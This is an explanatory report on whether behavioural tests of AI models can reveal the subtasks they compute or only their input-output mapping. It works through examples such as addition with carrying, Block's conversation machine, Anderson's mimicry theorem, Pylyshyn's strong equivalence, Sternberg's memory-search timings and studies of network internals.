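# Can behavioural evaluations reveal the subtasks an AI model performs, or only its input-output mapping?

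## Tasks, their parts and their subtasks

A behavioural evaluation tests an AI model using only the inputs testers give it and the outputs it returns. In a benchmark, for example, testers give a model a set of questions and count how many it answers correctly. The count is evidence about the model's input-output mapping, which pairs each possible input with the output the model gives. Developers and researchers often also want to know which subtasks the model performs, meaning the steps that lead from the question to the answer. Researchers disagree about whether behavioural tests can establish what these subtasks are, and the disagreement draws on the philosophy of psychology as much as on computer science.

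The systems at issue are mostly language models, which are programs that take in text and assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write an answer, the program selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that it stores after training and applies to every question. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights and a particular text. The internal evidence about a model consists of its weights and activations. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions improve, and no programmer writes in the steps of addition, so developers can know that a model adds correctly without knowing how it does so.

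### Tasks and their parts

A task is a function *f* from inputs to correct outputs, together with a rule for what counts as success. For adding two whole numbers, *f* maps the pair (47, 38) to 85. The success rule might allow only the digits "85", or it might also allow "eighty-five". Mathematically, a function is just a set of input-output pairs, so two functions with the same pairs are the same function. *Behavior versus structure*, a text on research into artificial agents, concludes that a function therefore carries no information about how a system produces those pairs.

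Researchers in language technology use much the same definition. *Language Tasks and Language Games* (Schlangen, 2019) treats a language task as a mapping that must fit a description, usually an informal one such as "translation". It adds that researchers often also specify the task through a dataset of examples. Such a dataset is finite even when the mapping is infinite. *Task composition*, an undated essay on the design of AI systems, also pairs a mapping with criteria for evaluating the outputs.

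The mapping that defines a task can differ from the mapping of a system that attempts it. Suppose a program adds each column of digits correctly but never carries from the units to the tens. Its output for 47 + 38 is 75 instead of 85. The program is correct only when the last digits add up to less than ten, which happens for 55 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, and so for 55 per cent of pairs of numbers from 0 to 99.

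A part of a task is a smaller mapping that the task's own mapping fully determines. One kind of part keeps *f* but restricts the inputs, for example to sums in which both numbers are below 50, or to sums that involve no carry. Another kind keeps the inputs but reads the outputs more coarsely, giving *r*(*f*(*x*)), where *r* is a rule for reading outputs. The last digit of a sum is a part of addition in this sense, since *r* keeps the 5 when *f* gives 85. Whether the sum is even and whether it exceeds 80 are also parts. Any system that gets the sum right also gets these right, however it works inside.

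A quantity can be determined from the output alone if and only if it has the same value for any two inputs that share an output. The carry in 47 + 38 fails this test. Adding 7 and 8 gives 15, so column addition carries a 1. But 50 + 35 is also 85, and its last digits add up to 5, so there is nothing to carry. The answer 85 therefore doesn't determine whether there was a carry.

Whether a system computes the carry is a fact about the system, and it does not follow from the arithmetical fact that the problem has one. Anyone who sees the problem can work out the carry, but the same is true of every other fact about the inputs. Anyone given 47 + 38 could establish that 47 is prime, for example, but nobody would conclude that a machine which adds the two numbers has tested 47 for primality.

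### Subtasks and algorithms

An algorithm is the arrangement of steps by which a system gets from input to output. Ximera, an online platform for mathematics courses, describes an algorithm as "a recipe for carrying out a calculation". A subtask is an intermediate result that a particular algorithm computes. The algorithm first computes the subtask, *g*(*x*), and then the answer, *f*(*x*) = *h*(*g*(*x*)), where *h* is the remaining steps.

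Adding 47 and 38 by the school method shows what *g* and *h* have to contain. The first stage adds 7 and 8, writes down 5 and carries 1. It passes on an intermediate result made up of the finished digit 5, the carry 1 and the tens digits 4 and 3. The second stage computes 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 and puts the 8 in front of the 5 to give 85. The carry alone could not be the intermediate result, because 19 + 19 also carries a 1 but equals 38.

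Other procedures reach 85 by other routes.

| Procedure | What happens between 47 + 38 and 85 | Is a carry computed? |
|---|---|---|
| Column addition | 7 + 8 gives 5 and a carry of 1; then 4 + 3 + 1 gives 8 | Yes |
| Partial sums | 40 + 30 gives 70, and 7 + 8 gives 15; then 70 + 15 | Not as a separate digit |
| Two rods and a scale | A rod of 47 mm and a rod of 38 mm lie end to end; the scale reads 85 | No |
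| Table of stored sums | The entry for (47, 38) contains 85 | No |

All four procedures produce the last digit of the sum as part of their answer. In column addition this digit is also an intermediate result, because it is finished before the first digit. The same quantity can therefore be both a part of the task and a subtask of one algorithm. Partial sums are harder to classify, because ten of the fifteen units end up among the tens, which could be described as carrying. How finely one describes an algorithm affects which subtasks one finds in it, so anyone who claims that a system "carries" needs to state what would count as carrying.

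The table of stored sums is practical for small numbers. All pairs from 0 to 99 need 10,000 entries, far fewer than the billions of weights in a large language model. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) considers a finite rulebook that has to answer any arithmetic question. Because there are infinitely many questions and each table entry takes up space, the book cannot store every answer and must contain rules, such as rules for carrying. The argument is sound, but it leaves open which rules the book contains. It also applies only to a system that answers correctly for numbers of any size, and testers can check only finitely many sums. Choi's own classification of systems depends on something other than their outputs, since a circuit that needs more components for longer numbers falls into a different class from a program of fixed length, even where the two give identical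 answers over any finite range.

A function *f* can also be factorised in many ways. A function *g* can serve as its first stage whenever any two inputs with the same *g*-value also have the same *f*-value, since *h* can then assign each *g*-value its answer. For example, *g* can copy the input and leave *h* to compute *f*, or *g* can compute *f* and *h* can return the result unchanged. Addition factors through a primality test if *g* computes the sum and records whether the first number is prime, and *h* discards that record. The same construction works for any property of the inputs, so the existence of a factorisation is no evidence that a system uses it. A system uses a factorisation only if some internal state takes on the values of *g* and the rest of the computation depends on that state. Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for such a state and intervene on it,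 for instance by altering what seems to be the carry in an addition.

### Marr's levels and Cummins's analysis of capacities

The best-known account of the distinction between task and algorithm is in *Vision* (1982), by the neuroscientist David Marr. Marr proposed describing any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is appropriate. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the system encodes its inputs and outputs and the steps that transform one into the other. The level of implementation covers the physical device. In Marr's example of a cash register, addition belongs to the computational level, while decimal numerals and the rule for carrying belong to the level of representation and algorithm. Tasks and their parts are computational in Marr's sense, and subtasks are algorithmic. A language model's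 weights and activations are closer to implementation, although they are numbers and different chips can process the same numbers.

In *Functional Analysis*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1975) described a strategy for explaining a capacity, such as the capacity to multiply, by breaking it down into other capacities that amount to it when exercised in an organised way. An assembly line can build a product because each station can do its own job and the jobs happen in a certain order. A person who knows nothing about cooking can bake a cake by following a recipe in which no single instruction calls for special skill. On this account, an item has a function only relative to an analysis. The heart functions as a pump relative to an account of how blood carries food and oxygen around the body, and stirring has different functions in different recipes.

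Cummins also held that an analysis explains more when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the one under study, when they differ from it in kind, and when their organisation accounts for more of that capacity. This standard rules out the factorisation of addition through primality, since testing for primality is no simpler than adding. But it ranks analyses by how much they would explain if they were true, so two analyses that meet it, such as column addition and partial sums, can still be rival explanations of the same system.

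Cummins took up that difficulty in a later essay, *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*. The capacity to multiply 27 by 32 breaks down into the capacities to multiply 2 by 7, to add 5 and 1, and so on. These are capacities of the whole person, and as far as anyone knows no component of the brain has them. A theorist who has found a way to compute something therefore still needs a reason to think the brain does it that way. Cummins thought such a reason could be found, but only if the analysis ends in capacities that the make-up of the actual system can explain. Neural networks raise the same question even when no one starts with a method. A programmer can train a network on examples of a task without having any idea how to do it, and may afterwards still have little idea how the network does it.

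The same essay raises a doubt about starting from the mapping at all. The mapping is easy to state for multiplication but not for chess, because good players choose different moves in the same position, and one player may choose differently on different days. Cummins concluded that in practice the only way to specify a chess function is to write an algorithm for computing it. If that is right, task and algorithm can be clearly separated only where correct outputs can be stated in advance. Testers can reduce the problem by defining the chess task by games won and leaving the moves open, but then two systems may both succeed at the task while their input-output mappings differ. Addition is a good test case partly because it does not have this complication.

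### What counts as output

Whether a result is part of a task depends on what testers treat as the output. The narrowest choice is the final answer, which for 47 + 38 is "85".

A wider definition of output includes the probabilities that the model assigns to possible tokens. Imagine two models that both answer "85". One spreads its remaining probability evenly over hundreds of other numbers, while the other places most of it on "75", the result of adding the columns and forgetting the carry. The wider definition separates these two mappings, which the narrower one treats as equal. The second model's probabilities would make it more plausible that it adds by columns, but it could instead have memorised sums from text in which people had made that mistake.

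Written reasoning widens the output further. Many language models write a chain of thought, text in the form of reasoning steps, before they answer. If a model writes that 7 and 8 make 15 and that it carries 1, and testers count this text as output, they can read the carry there, and it becomes part of the larger task of adding two numbers and showing the working. Whether the written carry played any role in producing the "85" is a separate question.

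Response time is the least obvious candidate for inclusion in a system's output. Cummins described two machines that multiply. One uses the method of partial products taught in schools, and the other adds a number to itself repeatedly. They always give the same product, but the machine that adds repeatedly takes twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12, while the response time of the other rises in steps with the number of digits. The machines therefore have the same input-output mapping if the output is only the product, but different mappings if it includes response time.

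Cummins regarded the delay as a side effect of how a machine multiplies, not as part of its capacity to multiply, and thought that such side effects could help decide between rival theories of the same capacity. However, one could build a third machine that calculates how long repeated addition would have taken and delays its answers to match. That machine computes its timing, and an observer with a stopwatch might struggle to tell it from a machine that really adds repeatedly. Timing is also of limited use with language models, because a standard model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token it writes. The time it takes therefore depends heavily on the length of its text and on how busy the computers are.

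A model returns all of these, so a test that uses any of them is still behavioural. Activations are not output in this sense, even when evaluators can record them.

### Two uses of the word "subtask"

Research papers have no settled terms for distinguishing parts from subtasks, and many use "subtask" for what this report calls a part. For example, lm-evaluation-harness is a widely used program for running benchmarks, and its documentation, *Concepts & Architecture*, calls the components of MMLU subtasks. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and each component is the set of questions in one subject.

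*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) formally defines this usage. A task is a probability distribution over input-output pairs, and its subtasks are obtained by partitioning the space of pairs. For example, addition problems that require at least one carry form one subtask, and problems that require none form another. Each subtask is the same mapping as addition, restricted to fewer inputs. A table of stored sums could answer every problem in the first subtask correctly without computing a carry.

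After dividing a task in this way, Sun used internal evidence to test whether a model handles the cells alike. The study sorted addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. For each group, Sun disabled the connections inside Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, one at a time and recorded how much its performance changed. The resulting profiles fell into about five families. Problems with the longer number first belonged to a different family from problems with the longer number second, although the order does not affect the sum. Reversing a pair of lengths also changed accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 per cent. The mapping of addition determined the 64 groups in advance but could not have determined the five families, which are a property of Gemma.

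Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024), in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, use the word in the other sense, defining sub-tasks in terms of an algorithm. They draw the algorithm's run on a given input as a graph, in which each node holds an intermediate value and each value results from a primitive operation on earlier ones. Sub-tasks are pieces of this graph. For multiplying long numbers, the primitive operations are multiplying a number by a single digit and adding. A machine that multiplied by repeated addition would have a different graph, with no single-digit multiplication in it.

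They then made each sub-task a separate task and trained language models on the sub-tasks and the full task together. In one puzzle, which requires following a trail of matching words through a list, the model learned every sub-task almost perfectly. But it needed about a million examples to learn the full puzzle, roughly ten times as many as for all the sub-tasks together, and it learned the puzzle hardly any faster than a model that had never seen the sub-tasks. Thomm and colleagues suspect that the model did not reuse what it had learned. Their evidence is indirect, since it comes from counting training examples, but it shows why being able to do a step on request and using that step inside a longer computation need separate names.

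Teachers also mix the two ideas. The IRIS Center's *Sample Task Analysis*, a worked example for teachers, breaks the addition of two two-digit numbers into four steps, one of which includes writing the carried digit above the tens column. These are the steps of column addition, which is only one way to do the task. A child who adds the tens first would do the same task by different steps.

Engineers who build a system out of separate components can choose its subtasks. *Task composition* describes a question-answering service that one team might build as a single unit and another might divide into rewriting the question, retrieving documents and composing a reply. The divided version certainly performs these subtasks, because the team built a component for each, but a single trained network that gives the same replies might not.

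People who evaluate language technology met this problem three decades ago. In *Report of the Study Group on Assessment and Evaluation*, written for the European Commission, Crouch, Gaizauskas and Netter (1995) define a task as a mapping from input objects to output objects, but warn that "input-output mappings do not completely define tasks". They had in mind tasks such as parsing, where the output is a grammatical structure. Different theories of grammar call for different structures, so two parsers may do recognisably the same job with different output formats. This reason is slightly different from the one the addition example suggests.

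Crouch and colleagues described a hypothetical neural network that analyses language in one piece, with no separate components for word forms, syntax and meaning. A designer of modular systems would maintain that the network performs all three tasks. The network's own designer might reply that these are not genuine tasks, since nothing in the system corresponds to them. To keep this dispute out of evaluation, Crouch and colleagues separated the structure of a task from the structure of a system. They accepted that a task may have more than one decomposition and let evaluators apply whichever one suited their comparison to the system being evaluated.

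That is a reasonable policy for comparing products, but it means making no claim about what goes on inside them, and AI researchers often make such claims. Schlangen reconstructs the argument researchers often use to justify a new benchmark: an agent needs certain capabilities to be good at the task, competent speakers have those capabilities too, and so a model that masters the task brings the field nearer to modelling competent speakers. The step from the task to the capabilities needs separate support. Schlangen imagines a test in which a model has to judge whether statements about pictures are true, and the true statements happen to be exactly those that mention giraffes. A model could then answer every question correctly without processing the pictures.

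## The view that outputs reveal only the mapping

The most sceptical view is that a behavioural evaluation can at best establish a model's input-output mapping, and provides no evidence about the subtasks the model performs to produce it.

1. Many different algorithms compute the same function.
2. A behavioural test samples only the function: testers supply some inputs and record the outputs.
3. If two algorithms give the same output for every input, every such test has the same result whichever of them the model runs.
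4. A result favours one hypothesis over another only if the two hypotheses make that result probable to different degrees.
5. Therefore no behavioural test can favour one algorithm over another that has the same outputs.

Step 4 follows from Bayes's theorem. Let *A* be the hypothesis that a model uses column addition, *B* the hypothesis that it uses partial sums, and *E* the record of a test. Then

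P(*A*|*E*) / P(*B*|*E*) = [P(*E*|*A*) / P(*E*|*B*)] × [P(*A*) / P(*B*)].

When both hypotheses predict the same answers, the ratio in the first bracket is 1 and the test does not change the odds. A researcher who thought column addition twice as likely as partial sums before seeing a million correct answers should still think it twice as likely afterwards. There may be good reasons for those odds from outside the test, such as the number of textbooks that teach column addition.

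The argument is valid, but it applies only to algorithms with the same outputs. This excludes algorithms that make different mistakes, and also those that take different amounts of time if testers count time as output. A sceptic therefore also has to show that different algorithms with the same outputs exist in the cases that matter.

### Two gaps between a test score and an algorithm

A test has finitely many questions, so it may not cover a model's whole input-output mapping. Testers can check all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, but there are about 10^40 pairs of 20-digit numbers, so for those they have to generalise from a sample. If they choose 3,000 pairs at random and the model adds every pair correctly, they can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on such pairs is below 0.1 per cent. But the model could still get up to about 10^37 pairs wrong. The errors might also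 cluster in sums that random sampling would almost never pick, such as those in which a carry from the units passes through every other column.

The whole mapping does not reveal the steps that produce it, which leaves an algorithm gap. Someone who had all 10^40 answers, all correct, would still have no reason to think the model used column addition rather than partial sums. Asking more questions cannot narrow this gap, but extra assumptions about the machine can, as Edward Moore's 1956 theorem on machines with finitely many internal states shows.

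Testing a model on new questions can narrow the sampling gap, but not the algorithm gap. New sums can expose a model that has only memorised the answers to old ones, because its mapping differs from addition and it gets the new sums wrong. If two models add correctly by different procedures, their answers to new sums cannot show which procedure each one uses.

### Block's conversation machine

The best-known illustration of the algorithm gap is a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). There are finitely many series of sentences that a typist could type in an hour, because English has finitely many words. Block imagined a large, clever and well-funded team picking out every series that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. The team might decide which replies are sensible by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would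 say.

The team records these conversations on tape. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and prints its fourth. The machine can continue for an hour, and a longer tape would allow a longer conversation.

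Block argued against a definition of intelligence inspired by the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages. The definition says that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. Block's machine has that capacity, but in his view it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism. He did not require that processing to be human, and he thought it would be chauvinism to deny intelligence to Martians who behaved as people do but processed information very differently.

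Philosophers still dispute what Block's machine proves about intelligence. A later paper, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than the nature of its processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. The argument about subtasks doesn't depend on this dispute, because it requires only that a system that retrieves a reply and one that works it out can print the same words. For example, if a judge asks Block's machine for the sum of 47 and 38, it prints "85" without adding the numbers.

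### The reply from size

Block argued that his machine only has to be logically possible, because a definition fails if there could be a single counterexample. He was answering the objection that nobody could build it, which he illustrated with a calculation. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block supposed, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

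That answer is effective against a definition, but researchers who want to know what an actual model does can rule out any algorithm too large to fit inside it. A complete table for adding two 20-digit numbers needs about 10^40 entries. A model with 10^12 weights, each stored in 16 bits, holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Even at one bit per entry, the table would be more than 10^26 times too large.

The training text is also far too small to contain such a table. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reports that Google trained PaLM 2 on 3.6 trillion tokens. Even if a model had memorised ten trillion 20-digit sums, the chance that a randomly chosen pair would be among them is about 1 in 10^27. A model that adds a handful of random pairs correctly without a calculator is therefore not simply retrieving stored sums.

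The reply from size therefore shows that the model does not use a complete lookup table. Testers can reach this conclusion about the model's internals without examining its activations, but they need to know roughly how large the model is, which they don't learn from its answers. Block made a similar point about an amended definition of intelligence as giving sensible replies without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. He observed that adding this condition already makes intelligence depend on internal processing.

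The model's size does not show which compact algorithm it uses. Column addition needs only the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. A second procedure could split each 20-digit number into five four-digit blocks, look up the sum of each pair of blocks in a table of 10^8 entries, and carry only from one block to the next. A third could work from the left and check, before writing each digit, whether the columns to its right will produce a carry. All three would fit easily into 10^12 weights and give the right answer for all 10^40 pairs, but the second never computes a carry from the units to the tens.

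The reply is also weaker for familiar questions and for short ones, such as two-digit sums, because neural networks are good at memorising. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which networks learned randomly assigned labels for millions of items, where there was no rule to find. They propose treating the idea that language models work like Block's machine as a null hypothesis, to be refuted by evidence. They argue that the models do more than retrieve, because they can blend patterns from their training text into new outputs. However, rejecting pure retrieval does not identify the procedure the models use instead.

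### Quine on fitting a rule and being guided by it

Linguists face the same choice between compact sets of rules. A grammar is a finite set of rules that generates an unlimited number of sentences, and different grammars can generate the same ones. For example, "Mary saw the dog" consists of a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase. One grammar for sentences of this form first joins the verb to the second noun phrase, making "saw the dog" a unit, while another first joins it to the first noun phrase, making "Mary saw" a unit. Given the same vocabulary, both grammars allow the same sentences, so a linguist who only asks speakers which sentences are acceptable can't use the answers to choose between them.

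The philosopher W. V. Quine used such cases in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970) to distinguish behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour that is guided by one. Behaviour fits a rule whenever the rule describes it correctly. A falling stone fits the law of falling bodies, and English speakers fit every grammar that generates the right sentences. A rule guides behaviour only if it is one of the behaviour's causes, and Quine's clearest case was a person who knows the rule and can state it.

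Linguists who followed Noam Chomsky held that speakers are implicitly guided by one particular grammar, even though they cannot state its rules. Quine asked what evidence could support this claim, though he did not dismiss it as meaningless. Speakers' judgements about which sentences are acceptable could not support it, because rival grammars allow the same sentences. He suggested that the evidence would have to come from other dispositions, such as a speaker's acceptance of some ways of transforming one sentence into another but not others.

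A model that adds correctly likewise fits column addition, partial sums and the procedure with blocks. The claim that it carries means that carrying causally guides it, since nobody expects to find a rule stated in the weights. Quine's request for further evidence applies to that claim too. He denied that one kind of behaviour could separate equivalent grammars, but he looked to other behaviour to do it, so his position is less sceptical than the numbered argument might suggest.

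Chomsky replied that linguistics is no worse off here than physics. Every theory goes beyond its evidence, and physicists do not stop believing in a particle because a rival theory might fit the same observations. This is a fair answer to anyone who infers that there is no fact about which grammar a speaker uses, but it does not help someone choose between two specific grammars with only a list of acceptable sentences.

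### Anderson's mimicry argument

Psychologists often measure how long people take to answer, as well as whether they answer correctly. John Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that even these measurements would not settle a dispute among psychologists at the time about how people store mental images. Some believed that people store them in a picture-like form. Others, including Zenon Pylyshyn, believed that people store them as propositions, meaning abstract descriptions that can be true or false.

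Anderson, like Pylyshyn, started from the premise that a form of representation predicts nothing until a theorist adds the processes that operate on it. In his notation, a model encodes a stimulus *S* as an internal state *E*(*S*), a process *T* transforms that state, and a process *D* turns the result into the response, *D*(*T*(*E*(*S*))).

Now take a rival form of representation and a function *f* that translates each state of the original model into a state of the rival. The translation must never merge two different states, and there must be a way to compute the reverse translation, *f*⁻¹. The rival model then needs three components:

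- *E*\*(*S*) = *f*(*E*(*S*)), which encodes the stimulus in the new form;
- *T*\* = *f* ∘ *T* ∘ *f*⁻¹, which translates back, applies the old process and translates forward again;
- *D*\* = *D* ∘ *f*⁻¹, which translates back and responds as before.

Each *f*⁻¹ cancels the *f* before it, so *D*\*(*T*\*(*E*\*(*S*))) = *D*(*T*(*E*(*S*))) for every stimulus. The rival also reproduces the original's response times if each of its steps takes as long as the corresponding step of the original.

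Anderson illustrated this with an experiment in which people see a tilted letter and judge whether it is normal or a mirror image. In the pictorial model, the letter is a grid of filled and empty squares. The model rotates the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored grid. In the propositional model, the letter is a list of statements about its lines, their lengths and the angles between them, with its orientation recorded as a number. The model changes that number in small steps, then compares the list with a stored list. Both models take longer when the letter is further from upright. Anderson thought that assuming slow changes in a number was no more arbitrary than assuming slow rotation of a grid.

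He allowed that physiological evidence could in principle decide the matter, but he thought such evidence was a long way off. He thought parsimony and efficiency might show whether people use one code or two, but doubted that they could show what the codes are like. He also pointed out that a failed prediction refutes a model and all the models equivalent to it, so behavioural experiments can still eliminate whole families of theories.

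Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. He alleged five fallacies, including the assumption that an invertible function always relates the states of rival theories. The proof does need that assumption. If one theory discards a distinction that the other keeps, no translation can restore it, and the two theories may predict different behaviour. Hayes-Roth also denied that a propositional model deserves equal credibility merely because someone can make it fit data that first supported an image model. In his view, different representations can produce qualitatively different performance.

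Pylyshyn shared Anderson's preference for propositions but rejected the claim that behaviour leaves the question open. Translating back and forth takes work, and Anderson could guarantee matching times only by assuming that the rival translates quickly enough. Pylyshyn wanted theorists to fix the mind's basic operations once, for all tasks, so that they could not adjust speeds case by case. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* reports that he regarded "relative complexity evidence" as the main way to choose between programs with the same behaviour. Such evidence concerns how much more processing one problem requires than another, which is often estimated from response times.

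Anderson's theorem also gives less reason to doubt claims about subtasks than claims about representations. Since *f* never maps two different states to the same one, every intermediate result in the original model has a counterpart in the mimic. If the original has a state that records a carry, the mimic has one too, perhaps in binary instead of decimal notation, so it performs the same subtask in a different code. Anderson mentioned that psychologists may also be unable to tell serial from parallel processing. That is closer to a difference in steps, but his proof doesn't address it.

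### Networks that draw the same image

Thought experiments and theorems show that systems that work differently inside can produce the same outputs. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares real examples. Each network in the paper draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, which therefore shows the network's entire mapping at that resolution and leaves almost no gap between the sampled outputs and the full mapping.

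The first set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed fifteen pictures at a time, and a visitor chose one or more as parents. To produce the next fifteen, an evolutionary algorithm randomly altered the weights in the parents' networks and sometimes added neurons or connections. Nobody set a target in advance. Over many generations, visitors bred pictures including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

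To produce the matching networks, Kumar and colleagues first rewrote each evolved network in a standard layered form that performs exactly the same computation. This was necessary because gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, failed in all three attempts on the skull network's original, irregular structure. They then kept the layered architecture, replaced the weights with random ones, and used gradient descent to train the new network to reproduce the picture, running 100,000 steps on all 65,536 pixels of a 256 × 256 image. The two skulls look the same, and since both networks have the same architecture, any difference between them lies in the weights.

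Kumar and colleagues compared the networks in two ways. They mapped each neuron's activation across all the pixels, which shows what that neuron contributes. They also varied one weight at a time and looked at how the picture changed.

In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The whole network contains only 24 distinct activation patterns, and the remaining neurons pass on copies. The trained network has many more patterns, which form a disorderly patchwork, and symmetry is absent for twelve layers before appearing in the output layer. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the mouth or make one eye wink, while doing so in the trained network distorted the skull and usually destroyed its symmetry.

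The butterfly and the apple gave similar results. One weight in the evolved apple network controls only the side-to-side swing of the stem, while the trained network mixes the stem with the body of the apple. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' organisation "fractured" because the networks compute what could be one piece of information several times, and "entangled" because they mix features that could be separate.

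Kumar and colleagues chose which weight changes to illustrate, though they aimed for representative ones and published the full set. A pattern that looks disorderly neuron by neuron might look orderly in some combination of neurons. To test this, they changed many weights at once in random directions, and the evolved network's skull still varied in recognisable ways while the trained network's did not. The two networks' pictures match very closely but not perfectly, because training reduces the error without removing it.

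The comparison provides an example that the sceptical argument had lacked, of two actual networks with practically the same mapping but different intermediate results. Someone who saw only the two skulls could not tell which network computes a symmetrical pattern as an intermediate step. However, these networks are very small, and an evolved network is an unusual one to compare against. The experiment does not establish how often two language models that give the same answers differ in this way.

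Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models are fractured too, and their evidence here is behavioural. They asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it answered 9 in all three trials. When they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 in all three. They took this as clear evidence that GPT-3 used different algorithms for stationery and for animals. Six answers are weak evidence for this, because a single adding procedure that some words disrupt could produce the same errors. GPT-4, its successor, gets both sums right. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 might have learned one general procedure for counting things, or might have separate procedures that now all work, and its correct answers are consistent with both.

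## The view that well-designed tests can reveal subtasks

Many psychologists and some AI researchers agree that correct answers are weak evidence about subtasks, but think that a well-designed test can still reveal which subtasks a system performs. Two algorithms that give the same correct answers may fail or slow down on different problems. They may also differ in what else a system learns when it learns a new fact, and in what else it loses when it loses an old one. Any such difference can be a behavioural signature, a pattern expected from one candidate algorithm but not from its rivals.

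The sceptical argument doesn't cover differences in the mistakes or delays that rival algorithms produce. But testers can look for these differences only if someone has described the algorithms precisely enough to predict them. Even then, the result counts as evidence only against the algorithms the testers considered.

### Weak and strong equivalence

Zenon Pylyshyn called two programs weakly equivalent if they have the same input-output mapping, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* defines strong equivalence in terms of the programs' intermediate states. Each intermediate state *S* of one program must have exactly one counterpart *f*(*S*) in the other. Whenever the first program goes from *S*₁ to *S*₂, the second must go from *f*(*S*₁) to *f*(*S*₂).

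The same paper discusses an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer given 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 returns the same number, but given 6 it returns 126. One program that does this computes (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) and adds *n*. Another computes the same product and adds 2*n* − *n*. The programs are weakly equivalent, but computing 2*n* is a subtask of the second program only. Flanagan was inclined to accept both as explanations of the computer's behaviour. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* objects that they are incompatible hypotheses about which states the computer passes through, so at most one is true.

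Strong equivalence depends on what counts as a single step. John Anderson's propositional imitation of a pictorial model has a counterpart for every state of the original, so the two are strongly equivalent if translating back, transforming and translating forward together count as one step, but not if each translation is a separate step. This is one reason Pylyshyn wanted theorists to settle the mind's basic operations before comparing programs.

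LibreTexts' *Algorithms from Artifacts*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes three kinds of evidence that Pylyshyn allowed for strong equivalence. Relative complexity evidence includes response times like those of Cummins's two multiplying machines. Error evidence consists of the mistakes a system makes, especially under strain. People who forget to carry when they add in their heads are probably working column by column, whereas people who picture an abacus should make different mistakes. Intermediate state evidence consists of the results a system computes along the way. An observer can see these on an abacus, but might have to measure the activity of an electronic calculator's components to find them. That would be internal evidence, so purely behavioural tests rely mainly on timing and errors.

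### Sternberg's memory search

The psychologist Saul Sternberg ran a timing experiment in 1966. He showed people one to six digits, waited two seconds, and then showed them a single test digit. They pulled one lever if the digit had been on the list and another if it had not. They made few mistakes, and any correct way of searching the list would have given the same answers, so accuracy could not show how they searched.

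Response times could reveal how someone searches a memorised list of digits, because different searches should take different times. Let *s* be the number of digits on the list, *c* the time needed to compare the test digit with one of them, and *a* the time for everything else, such as reading the test digit and pulling the lever. Someone who checks the digits one at a time and finds no match makes *s* comparisons, so the response takes *a* + *cs*. Someone who stops at a match makes (*s* + 1)/2 comparisons on average, because the match is equally likely to be anywhere on the list. Their response time should therefore rise half as steeply with *s* when the test digit is on the list as when it isn't. Someone who always continues to the end takes *a* + *cs* whether or not the digit is on the list.

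Sternberg found that each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to response time, whether or not the test digit was on the list. If people had stopped searching when they found a match, searching a six-digit list would have taken about 133 milliseconds on average when it contained the test digit and 228 when it did not. The equal increases suggested an exhaustive search, in which people check the whole list even after finding the digit. The digit's position on the list also made no difference, as expected if the search is exhaustive.

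This algorithm is surprising because continuing to search after a match seems wasteful. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* uses it to argue that nobody should choose between theories of the mind by simplicity alone. A theorist who assumed that people search efficiently would have chosen a search that stops at the first match.

### What the task settles and what the timing adds

Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, distinguishes between what Sternberg could infer from the task and what he needed the response times to find. In the task, ink marks form digits, which stand for numbers. Whether the test number is on the list determines whether "yes" or "no" is true, which determines the correct lever. Sternberg attributed a matching series of five stages to the people he tested: encoding the marks, representing the numbers, identifying whether the test number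 is on the list, reaching a verdict and responding.

Rumana describes the match between these two series as a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves structure. It runs only from the task to the person, because a detailed description of the person contains steps that have no counterpart in the task. The task requires determining whether the number is on the list, but not checking the list in a particular order or continuing after a match. Sternberg learned about the exhaustive search only from the response times.

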